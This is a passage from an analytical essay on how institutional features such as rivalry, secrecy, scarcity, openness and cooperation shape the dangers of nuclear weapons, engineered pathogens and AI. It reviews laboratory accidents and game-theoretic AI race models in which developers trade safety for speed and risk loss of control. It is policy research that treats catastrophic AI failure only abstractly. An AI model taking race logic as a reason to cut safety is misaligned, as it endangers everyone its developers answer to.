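# How competition, secrecy, scarcity, openness and cooperation affect the dangers of powerful technologies

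## What does it mean to say that institutions make a technology more dangerous?

Governments, companies and universities develop the same dangerous technologies under different conditions. One laboratory may work in secret because its government fears a rival's laboratory, another may admit foreign inspectors, and a third may have competitors and only six months of money left. People who study nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that the amount of harm depends on these conditions as well as on the technology itself. This claim is hard to state precisely and even harder to test.

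VECTOR, a virus research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia, opened in 1974 and spent twenty years as a Soviet biological weapons research facility, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Blast Rocks Russian Facility Storing Smallpox and Ebola Viruses*. It worked in secret, against a superpower rival. Today it develops vaccines and is one of the two places in the world that keep live smallpox virus. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) visit every two years, and WHO must approve any study with the live virus before it begins, as *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?* describes. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* date the latest visit to November 2025.

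The public record gives little help in judging whether the earlier or the later VECTOR was more dangerous, though most people would answer at once. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists a Marburg virus infection at Koltsovo in 1990 and the death of a VECTOR researcher in 2004, after she pricked herself with a needle carrying Ebola. Taken at face value, those entries make the later laboratory look worse. WHO inspects the smallpox repository, so its visits may have had no bearing on the Ebola work. Even on smallpox, inspectors in 2016 found that VECTOR met the standards but asked for further work on some issues, according to The Moscow Times' *Explosion Hits Russian Lab That Houses Smallpox, Ebola Viruses* (2019).

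To say that an institution makes a technology more dangerous is to compare two worlds that contain the same technology. Write the expected harm under an institution $I$ as

$$H(I)=\sum_k p_k(I)\,h_k(I)$$

where $p_k(I)$ is the chance of a harm of kind $k$ under that institution and $h_k(I)$ is its size. The institution makes the technology more dangerous than some alternative $J$ if $H(I)>H(J)$. The sum can hide a great deal, because $I$ may do better than $J$ on one kind of harm and worse on another.

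Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that whether a discovery leads to ruin depends on its surroundings and on the order in which inventions arrive. A pathogen may be deadly to one population and harmless to another that has immunity, and it matters whether an effective missile shield comes before or after many states have long-range missiles. This view leaves more room for institutions than some people allow. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote of technological power in 1955 that "its danger is intrinsic". Nielsen does allow for an exception, a recipe so cheap and so hard to defend against that only suppressing the research would help, but institutions would still matter then because somebody would have to do the suppressing.

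*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposes asking whether a risk would stay roughly the same if one person behaved differently. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More careful engineers would have faced the same pressures, so the risk would plausibly have been about the same with them in charge. A single crash cannot establish this, since another firm under equal pressure might have left its brake on.

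A definition can also settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), concludes that racing raises catastrophic risk. That conclusion follows from the paper's assumption that racing means prioritizing being first over reducing risk. To find out whether rivalry reduces caution, researchers have to define rivalry by what developers stand to gain and then observe what developers do.

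### Five features of institutions

On that approach, competition means that developers gain from being ahead of one another. In its sharpest form, a development race, each gains from being first and so has a reason to trade safety for speed. Mathematical race models are used to study the separate question of whether developers make that trade.

Secrecy means withholding knowledge of a programme, its methods or its accidents from rivals, regulators, the public or the programme's own staff. Openness means sharing knowledge, materials, models or safety information, and the term is almost meaningless unless one specifies which. A government can be open about one of these and closed about the rest. During the Cold War, the United States developed a lock against the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons and shared the technology with the Soviet Union (Trager, 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge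 of Emerging Technologies*), but it did not share its bomb designs.

Scarcity may mean a shortage of money or time, of physical inputs, or of the prize. In 1955 American regulators licensed the Salk polio vaccine within a day, under political pressure. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, and Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Time was short, but haste was not the only cause. Swedish researchers had already presented evidence that the method for killing the virus did not work. Physical inputs are scarce when a would-be bomb builder lacks material. A prize is scarce when only one contestant can have it, as with a monopoly.

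Cooperation means that rivals limit, pool or jointly check their work, through a treaty, a shared institution or informal restraint. They can cooperate with or without verification, which means checking that a party does what it promised.

These features occur in many combinations, including secret cooperation and open competition. Britain merged its wartime bomb project into the American one in strict secrecy. Meta published the trained parameters of its Llama AI models while competing with OpenAI and Google. Rivals can also cooperate by restricting access to materials. The number of laboratories holding smallpox virus fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. Cooperation can even discourage open discussion. Dhawan and colleagues report that when an old influenza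 strain reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977, Western scientists refrained from discussing a laboratory origin in order to foster collaboration.

### Four kinds of danger

Analysts of AI usually divide its risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third category, structural risk, for harm that requires neither. Their example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one disputed reading, this helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as intended. "Structural risk" is too broad a label for comparing institutions because it covers both the pressure on decision-makers and the harm that results, so it helps to name the harms separately.

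The practical usage of "accident" covers any harm that nobody intended, including harm caused by negligence. Commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, took its author to object that the word seems to excuse negligence, which causes much of the danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this usage by replying that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

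Misuse by third parties covers misuse by terrorists, criminals, thieves and insiders who act for themselves. Manheim and Lewis point out that access to samples in a research laboratory made possible the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. War between rivals is a separate danger, because states that fear a first strike may fight even if every weapon works properly and stays with its owner. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) observes that neither side in the Cold War wanted the dangerous position they were both in. Finally, a successful developer may abuse its concentrated power over people who can no longer resist it. Trager worries that autonomous weapons could tighten authoritarian control.

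These dangers make one another worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives competition a separate risk score alongside misuse and organisational failure, then notes that competition may weaken safeguards and that organisational failures may widen access. It seems clearer to leave competition off the list of harms, since it kills people only by making accidents or wars more likely.

Each entry in the table below is a hypothesis about a mechanism. "Up" means the mechanism would increase the danger, and "down" means it would reduce it.

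| | Accident | Misuse by third parties | War between rivals | Abuse of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Up: developers cut testing to save time. Down: customers desert a product that fails. | Up: more developers mean more places to steal from. | Up: a side that fears falling behind may strike first. | Down: rivals check one another. Up: the winner of a race has no equal. |
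| Secrecy | Up: staff and regulators do not hear of faults. | Down: fewer people know the method. | Up: rivals assume the worst. Down: rivals see nothing to race against. | Up: nobody outside can object. |
| Scarcity | Up: too little money or time means less maintenance and testing. | Down: a shortage of inputs keeps most groups out. Up: unpaid staff may sell what they guard. | Up: both sides want a prize that only one can have. | Up: the owner of a scarce input has a hold over everyone who needs it. |
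| Openness | Down: published accident reports help others avoid the fault. Up: shared materials reach less careful hands. | Up: shared methods or models reach malicious people. Down: shared knowledge of flaws helps defenders. | Down: each side can see what the other lacks. | Down: shared models and knowledge break monopolies. |
| Cooperation | Down: partners hurry less and check more. Up: partners keep quiet about each other's accidents. | Down: partners guard materials jointly. Up: civilian aid spreads know-how. | Down: limits reassure both sides. Up: suspected cheating provokes a crisis. | Down: several partners must agree before any of them acts. Up: a joint project leaves no rival to check it. |

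A single proposal can therefore reduce one danger while increasing another. Trager suggests authorising a few states to hold advanced autonomous weapons, because those states would want to stop the weapons from spreading. That might well reduce misuse, but it would also leave the most capable weapons with governments that already have the most power.

### Three technologies

A nuclear bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction. The hard part of building one is getting the material. The simplest design drives together two pieces of enriched uranium, each small enough for one person to carry. But only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains the explosion, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. So a state needs an enrichment plant, or else reactors and chemical works to produce plutonium, all of which are large and expensive. Nine states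 have nuclear weapons, and Trager gives treaties and diplomacy some of the credit for keeping the number so low.

Altering pathogens, the microbes and viruses that cause disease, requires no such industry. The tools for editing their genes are cheap enough that some high schools teach gene editing. Pathogens are hard to contain because they multiply, and a worker who doesn't know she is infected can carry them home. In 2004, two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS. The infection spread to six or eleven people outside the institute (accounts differ), and one researcher's mother died. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3 per cent involved procedural errors by staff, which stronger physical barriers do little to prevent.

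A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust over weeks or months of training on thousands of specialised chips. Training is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. Trager makes the same distinction among autonomous weapons, where the software "spreads easily through copying" but a swarm of machines may require the resources of a large organisation. Someone who steals a large model still needs chips to run it. But a developer who releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, cannot recall the copies.

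### Why the evidence is hard to read

The worst outcomes are rare, which makes their probability hard to estimate. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Trager warns that this record supports only weak confidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent, the probability of eighty years without such a war would be $0.99^{80}\approx 0.45$. If it were 0.1 per cent, the probability would be $0.999^{80}\approx 0.92$. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, although the risks differ tenfold. Comparing institutions is harder still, because the same limited record must be divided between them.

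Accidents are more common, but the recorded counts are misleading. Suppose a programme has $\lambda$ accidents a year and outsiders learn of a fraction $q$. The public record then contains $q\lambda$ accidents a year. If secrecy doubles the accidents and halves the share that becomes public, the record does not change. Manheim and Lewis found 71 events involving the most dangerous pathogens over four decades, of which an earlier review of the medical literature had found three. They describe their list as a lower bound even for the United States and think it plausibly misses far more elsewhere. Accidents go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear for their reputations.

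Countries that ask their laboratories about accidents look more accident-prone because they record more of them. Canada confirmed 71 exposure incidents in 2024 alone, affecting 132 people, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). The two totals match by coincidence, and they can't be used to compare rates because the Canadian system covers a much wider range of pathogens. Accidents also go uncounted in programmes that aren't secret. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* found that 13 of 29 accidents at one Brazilian institute had gone unreported.

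Governments also keep work secret because they already think it dangerous, so secret programmes would be more dangerous than open ones even if secrecy did no harm. For biological weapons, there are no open programmes to compare with secret ones, because an international convention has banned their development since 1975 and any state that develops them has to hide the work.

The Soviet cases, which supply much of the evidence on secrecy, are also hard to interpret because Soviet citizens lacked a free press, independent courts and competitive elections. When anthrax escaped from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later. A democracy with an equally secret plant might or might not have behaved better. The few cases of secrecy in democracies are therefore especially useful.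 One again involves the polio vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues report that vaccine from a second American company, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio, and that the report on them stayed hidden from the public and from health authorities.

Sometimes a secretive programme is also the main source of evidence about its own accidents. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the first international report on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster relied on the Soviet delegation's account, which blamed the operators.

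Outside inspection can correct such accounts, and the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, which had reactors of the Chernobyl type, comes close to a before-and-after comparison. The Government of Lithuania's *Implementation of the Obligations of the Convention on Nuclear Safety in Lithuania* (1998) records that the design organisation had found the safety systems compliant with the established requirements. In 1997 an international panel concluded that the plant needed significant improvements before its operation could be considered tolerable, although the underlying safety analysis, which missing documentation had made harder, had found nothing that required a shutdown. Inspection probably does not explain the whole difference. The panel applied Western standards alongside the local ones, Ignalina was a civilian power station that was not part of any race, and engineers had already refitted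 it after Chernobyl, with new emergency rods that dropped fully into the core in under 2.5 seconds.

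## Why might competing developers take more risk than any of them wants?

Much of the case that competition is dangerous rests on mathematical models, because the record of accidents and wars is so limited. A model can show which assumptions are enough to make sensible developers accept a risk that all of them would rather avoid. People can then argue about whether those assumptions hold, since the model alone can't establish that real developers cut corners.

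Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the best-known model of this kind in *Racing to the precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016). They designed it for AI but think it applies to other technologies where reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

### A race between n teams

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each team also picks a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish.

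A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity. A team with $e=0$ does not mind who wins safely, while a team with $e=1$ finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The number $\mu$ sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If $\mu$ is 10, teams' skills usually differ by more than that, so skipping precautions seldom changes their finishing order. If $\mu$ is 0.1, even a small cut in precautions can decide who wins.

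Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, which here is a level of safety $s$ such that no team gains by choosing a different level if all the others choose $s$.

Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s-(1-e)s=es$, so the team gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

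$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

and the risk of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$. If $\mu\ge en$, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

Take $\mu=2$ and $e=1$. Two teams choose $s=1$, and there is no risk. Five teams choose $s=0.4$, and the risk is 0.60.

None of the five teams wants this outcome. Equal cuts to safety leave their order unchanged, so each still wins a fifth of the time and expects a payoff of $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. If all five had taken full precautions, each would have expected 0.20. But full precautions don't last, because any team can gain by being the only one to cut them. If four teams stay at $s=1$ and the fifth drops to 0.7, the fifth wins about 35 per cent of the time and expects $0.7\times0.35\approx0.245$, which is more than 0.20.

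Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk for five teams from 0.60 to 0.20. At zero enmity every team takes full precautions, so in this model the danger comes entirely from teams caring who wins. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### What the teams know about one another

Now let each team learn its own capability $x$ but nobody else's. Weak teams cut safety to compensate and strong ones have less need to, so the equilibrium is

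$$s(x)=\frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1.

If every team's capability is public, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level $s_{\text{top}}$, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below $s_{\text{top}}-\Delta$. Its payoff from winning equals its own safety level, while conceding gives it $(1-e)s_{\text{top}}$. It therefore prefers to concede as long as $s_{\text{top}}\le\Delta/e$, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$ without being overtaken. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

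Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have gives the following risks of disaster for $\mu=2$.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Information increases the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every case, including those in which it is so far ahead or behind that cutting corners would make no difference. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means every other team is weak too. The chance of that shrinks like $1/\mu^n$ as $\mu$ grows. When all capabilities are public, the risk is high whenever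 the top two teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks much more slowly, like $1/\mu$.

When both enmity and $\mu$ are low, however, public information is safer than private information. With two teams and $e=\mu=0.5$, the risk is 0.78 if each team knows only its own capability and 0.67 if all capabilities are public. Under private information, weaker teams make up most of their deficit by cutting safety. This brings the teams' scores close together, so a small further cut is likely to move a team past a rival. Under public information, a runner-up that doesn't much mind losing gives up early, and the leader has less need to cut safety. The risk is lowest, at 0.50, when no team knows any capability, even its own.

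This result applies only to openness about who is ahead. The model leaves out safety methods and accident reports that teams could share, so it gives no reason to keep those secret. Armstrong and his co-authors also concede that hiding progress makes it harder for teams to build the trust that would lower enmity.

I put less weight on the finding about a team's knowledge of its own progress. In the model, each team makes a single decision for the whole race, so a laboratory's leaders can't become more careful once they see that they are close to something dangerous. Results can change when developers adjust as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed continuously, and tied firms then pause as long as their technology is not too far ahead of safety.

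### Does adding competitors make it worse?

In the Armstrong model, more teams always raise the risk when capabilities are either unknown or public. Cutting safety harms a team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals, but the cut still raises its chance of winning by the same amount, $\varepsilon/\mu$. Private information can reverse the effect. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, the risk is 0.030 for two teams and 0.013 for five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

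Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models the race differently and reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, every player gets a working technology, and the most reckless player's choice determines the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone. The players then compete for a prize, and a player who imposed fewer restrictions has a stronger technology.

A player that becomes the most reckless now faces the full increase in risk, however many rivals it has. It benefits less when there are more rivals, because its extra strength is less likely to decide the contest. Suppose that the gain from winning is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and that a technology 5 per cent stronger than a single rival's wins about 81 per cent of the time. Polborn's formula then gives a catastrophe probability of 42 per cent with two players, 32 per cent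 with five and 21 per cent with ten. These figures are for the best equilibria. Maximum recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, because a player that holds back alone loses its chance of winning without reducing the risk.

The players in this model can have different preferences. Once one player has set the level of danger, a more cautious player loses nothing by matching it, so all of them choose the same level, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine that level. The finding that two is the worst number of players holds if even the most reckless player values victory no more than it fears catastrophe.

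*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find that a firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a firm that drops out will suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how company leaders can sincerely call AI a threat to humanity while spending billions on building it. It does not prove that they are sincere,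 since a leader who only wanted publicity could behave the same way.

Whether limiting firms' resources reduces the risk of disaster depends on the same threshold number of competitors. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few competitors, each may still spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk, but above the threshold, extra resources increase it. Limiting computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in a concentrated industry.

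I don't think these results support a general rule that fewer competitors are safer. Whether they are depends on whose carelessness causes the disaster, how the contest for the prize works, and whether newcomers bring their own resources. The claim that two developers are more dangerous than one is better supported, because a lone developer has no rival to outrun. But that claim covers only the risk of a disaster during development, and a lone winner could still abuse its power.

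### How much faster would competing laboratories go?

The models so far show more about the direction of effects than about their size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and acting together. He models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

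The hazard, or danger at any moment, rises with how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A laboratory that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends more months with a dangerous system. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one extra month of delay the value of a month, $V$. A value of 1 per cent means that the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

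Three laboratories under a common rule would accept another month whenever $V$ is at least $r$, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A laboratory in a race accepts it only if

$$V\ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\pi$ is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps in winning it.

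The change from $r$ to $Nr$ is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. If one laboratory's haste ends in catastrophe, all three lose everything, but the hasty one counts only its own loss. The remaining term comes from the contest for the prize. A month's head start lets one laboratory take some of the prize from its rivals, so that laboratory gains a lot while the three together gain nothing.

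Gan sets $r$ at 0.25 per cent a month, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half. With these values, laboratories under a common rule would delay for any month worth at least 0.25 per cent. Racing laboratories would delay only for a month worth at least about 8.3 per cent, and competition accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
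|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger that its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

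In the last row, capability research nearly halts. It gets 0.06 per cent of computing power, and it finishes within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The rule also maximises the laboratories' own payoffs, without counting the benefit to customers of having better AI sooner or the harm to victims outside the industry.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two causes, the contest or the externality, one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33 per cent, so removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is about 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory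 that ignores two-thirds of the damage reacts three times as strongly to every reason for haste, including the prize.

### Where the numbers come from

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the 50 per cent research share, then adjusted $\kappa$ until racing laboratories would choose that share. He acknowledges that these choices largely determine how much of the racing threshold comes from the contest. The example supports a narrower conclusion. If laboratories would race that fast in so dangerous a situation, impatience and the hazard externality alone could not explain it, because they justify refusing a month's delay only when it is worth no more than 0.75 per cent, and in this example it is worth 8.3 per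 cent.

The conclusions are weaker if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule cuts that chance to 3.8 per cent, and the average share of the gap due to the contest falls to 44 per cent.

If the assumed risk from a takeoff at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, the calibration fails, because no value of $\kappa$ makes laboratories choose a 50 per cent research share. They would go faster than that even without a prize. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates of the risk below this threshold, at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, for which researchers would presumably give higher figures, but the gap is uncomfortably small.

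The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Delay is then worth less, because each month of exposure is more dangerous. Laboratories still race, however. They devote all the computing power they can to capability research if $\kappa$ is held at its original value and the takeoff lasts 12 months or less.

### Restraint, publication and audits

In this model, one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk much less than a limit on every laboratory would. If one laboratory alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone.

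Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. In his baseline, the prize is exactly at the boundary between these two cases, and rivals do neither.

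His most surprising result is that openness can lead laboratories to choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, even without a rule. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because each laboratory's research now brings forward everyone's arrival and everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each laboratory therefore weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit when choosing its pace.

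This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous. In the Armstrong model, a team learns that it is behind but stays behind, whereas Gan's laboratories receive the discoveries themselves, so none of them is behind. The comparison suggests that publishing rankings of developers' progress while keeping their methods secret could be particularly bad.

In practice, publication would fall short of Gan's ideal. If a laboratory delays publishing by a few months, it regains a head start for those months, and if it keeps research to itself, the reason to hurry returns. Foreign rivals can also read whatever is published. The catastrophe in the model is a failure or loss of control over AI, so the model omits the danger that a terrorist might use published research.

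Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model every laboratory still has the same reason to race. A law that made all four promises binding would not change that.

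Audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every laboratory spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, even though the laboratories would respond by raising capability research to 75 per cent. That drop of 21 percentage points is slightly larger than the one a single laboratory achieves by almost stopping. Adding a common rule on speed would cut the probability to 4.1 per cent. But the accord does not require anything close to a fivefold increase in safety research, and Gan's model has no measure of how well auditors do their work.

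### Does safety cost speed?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Some precautions must make development slower or harder. Testing takes time, and the Uber engineers who switched off an emergency brake did so to make their car perform better. Other precautions make an AI more useful, since one that ignores its instructions is a poor product. Developers will take those whether or not they have rivals, so the models apply only to the remaining precautions. Nobody knows how large a share these are, and the models can't be used to find out because they assume a trade-off between safety and speed.

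Gan's argument for slowing down also assumes that safety research progresses during the extra time. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong exposure to a dangerous system, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Does the winner take most of the prize?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes. Gan's baseline gives a lead much less weight. A laboratory a full year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in this baseline, but it would be 49 per cent if a head start mattered half as much and 81 per cent if it mattered twice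 as much.

In some markets, a firm might do better by moving second. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy AI too early when the first mover has an advantage, but may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing is a mistake, and a mistake is easier to correct than an incentive is to change. However, developers' choices in the models depend on what they believe the prize is worth, so a developer who wrongly thinks second place is worthless will cut the same corners as one who is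 right.

Developers could also make the prize less lopsided by agreeing to share it. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the Armstrong model under which the winner donates a fraction $\tau$ of its profits to good causes. If teams consider a donation to be $e_d$ times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies their enmity by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_d}$$

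For $\tau=0.5$ and $e_d=0.4$, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. For the five teams that don't know any team's capability, this reduces the risk from 0.60 to 0.36. Collecting the money would be difficult, however. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company with a large enough windfall might become able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Does the disaster strike everyone?

People may risk a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including themselves, in order to win. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled that when colleagues raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. Polborn points out that somebody who truly believed this would accept no extra risk to win. But Compton then set a limit of about three in a million and went ahead when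 the calculated risk was slightly lower.

In the race models, developers take more risk when a disaster would ruin all of them than when it would ruin only the winner. The Armstrong formula can be reworked for an accident that ruins only the winner and leaves each loser with its $1-e$. The equilibrium safety level is then $s=1-e+\mu/n$, up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with $\mu=2$ and enmity 0.5 would run a risk of 0.10, compared with 0.20 when the disaster is shared. Losing is less attractive when the winner may destroy everyone, so teams take more risks to avoid it. At full enmity the two cases are the same, because a loser gets nothing even if the winner avoids disaster.

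Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a related conclusion with a model from finance in which developers can wait or go ahead. The race stops only if each developer must itself bear the cost of ruin, and Tan calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. Such liability is feasible for a crashed car or a leaked virus, where the company and the courts survive the accident, but much less useful against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

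## Can rivals restrain themselves, and must they see each other's progress?

Real developers watch one another and can change course, unlike the teams in the Armstrong model. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why rivals who both want to slow down might fail to.

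### When restraint can last

The same two economists give a fuller answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold represents what safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady speed $g$ between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pacing means slowing down so that safety work can keep up, which in this model means moving along the threshold at speed $g$.

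A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both advance together, each firm's profits therefore grow at $\alpha-\beta$. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard $\lambda$, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, changing rate. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when

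$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)\le\lambda\le(1-g)\alpha$$

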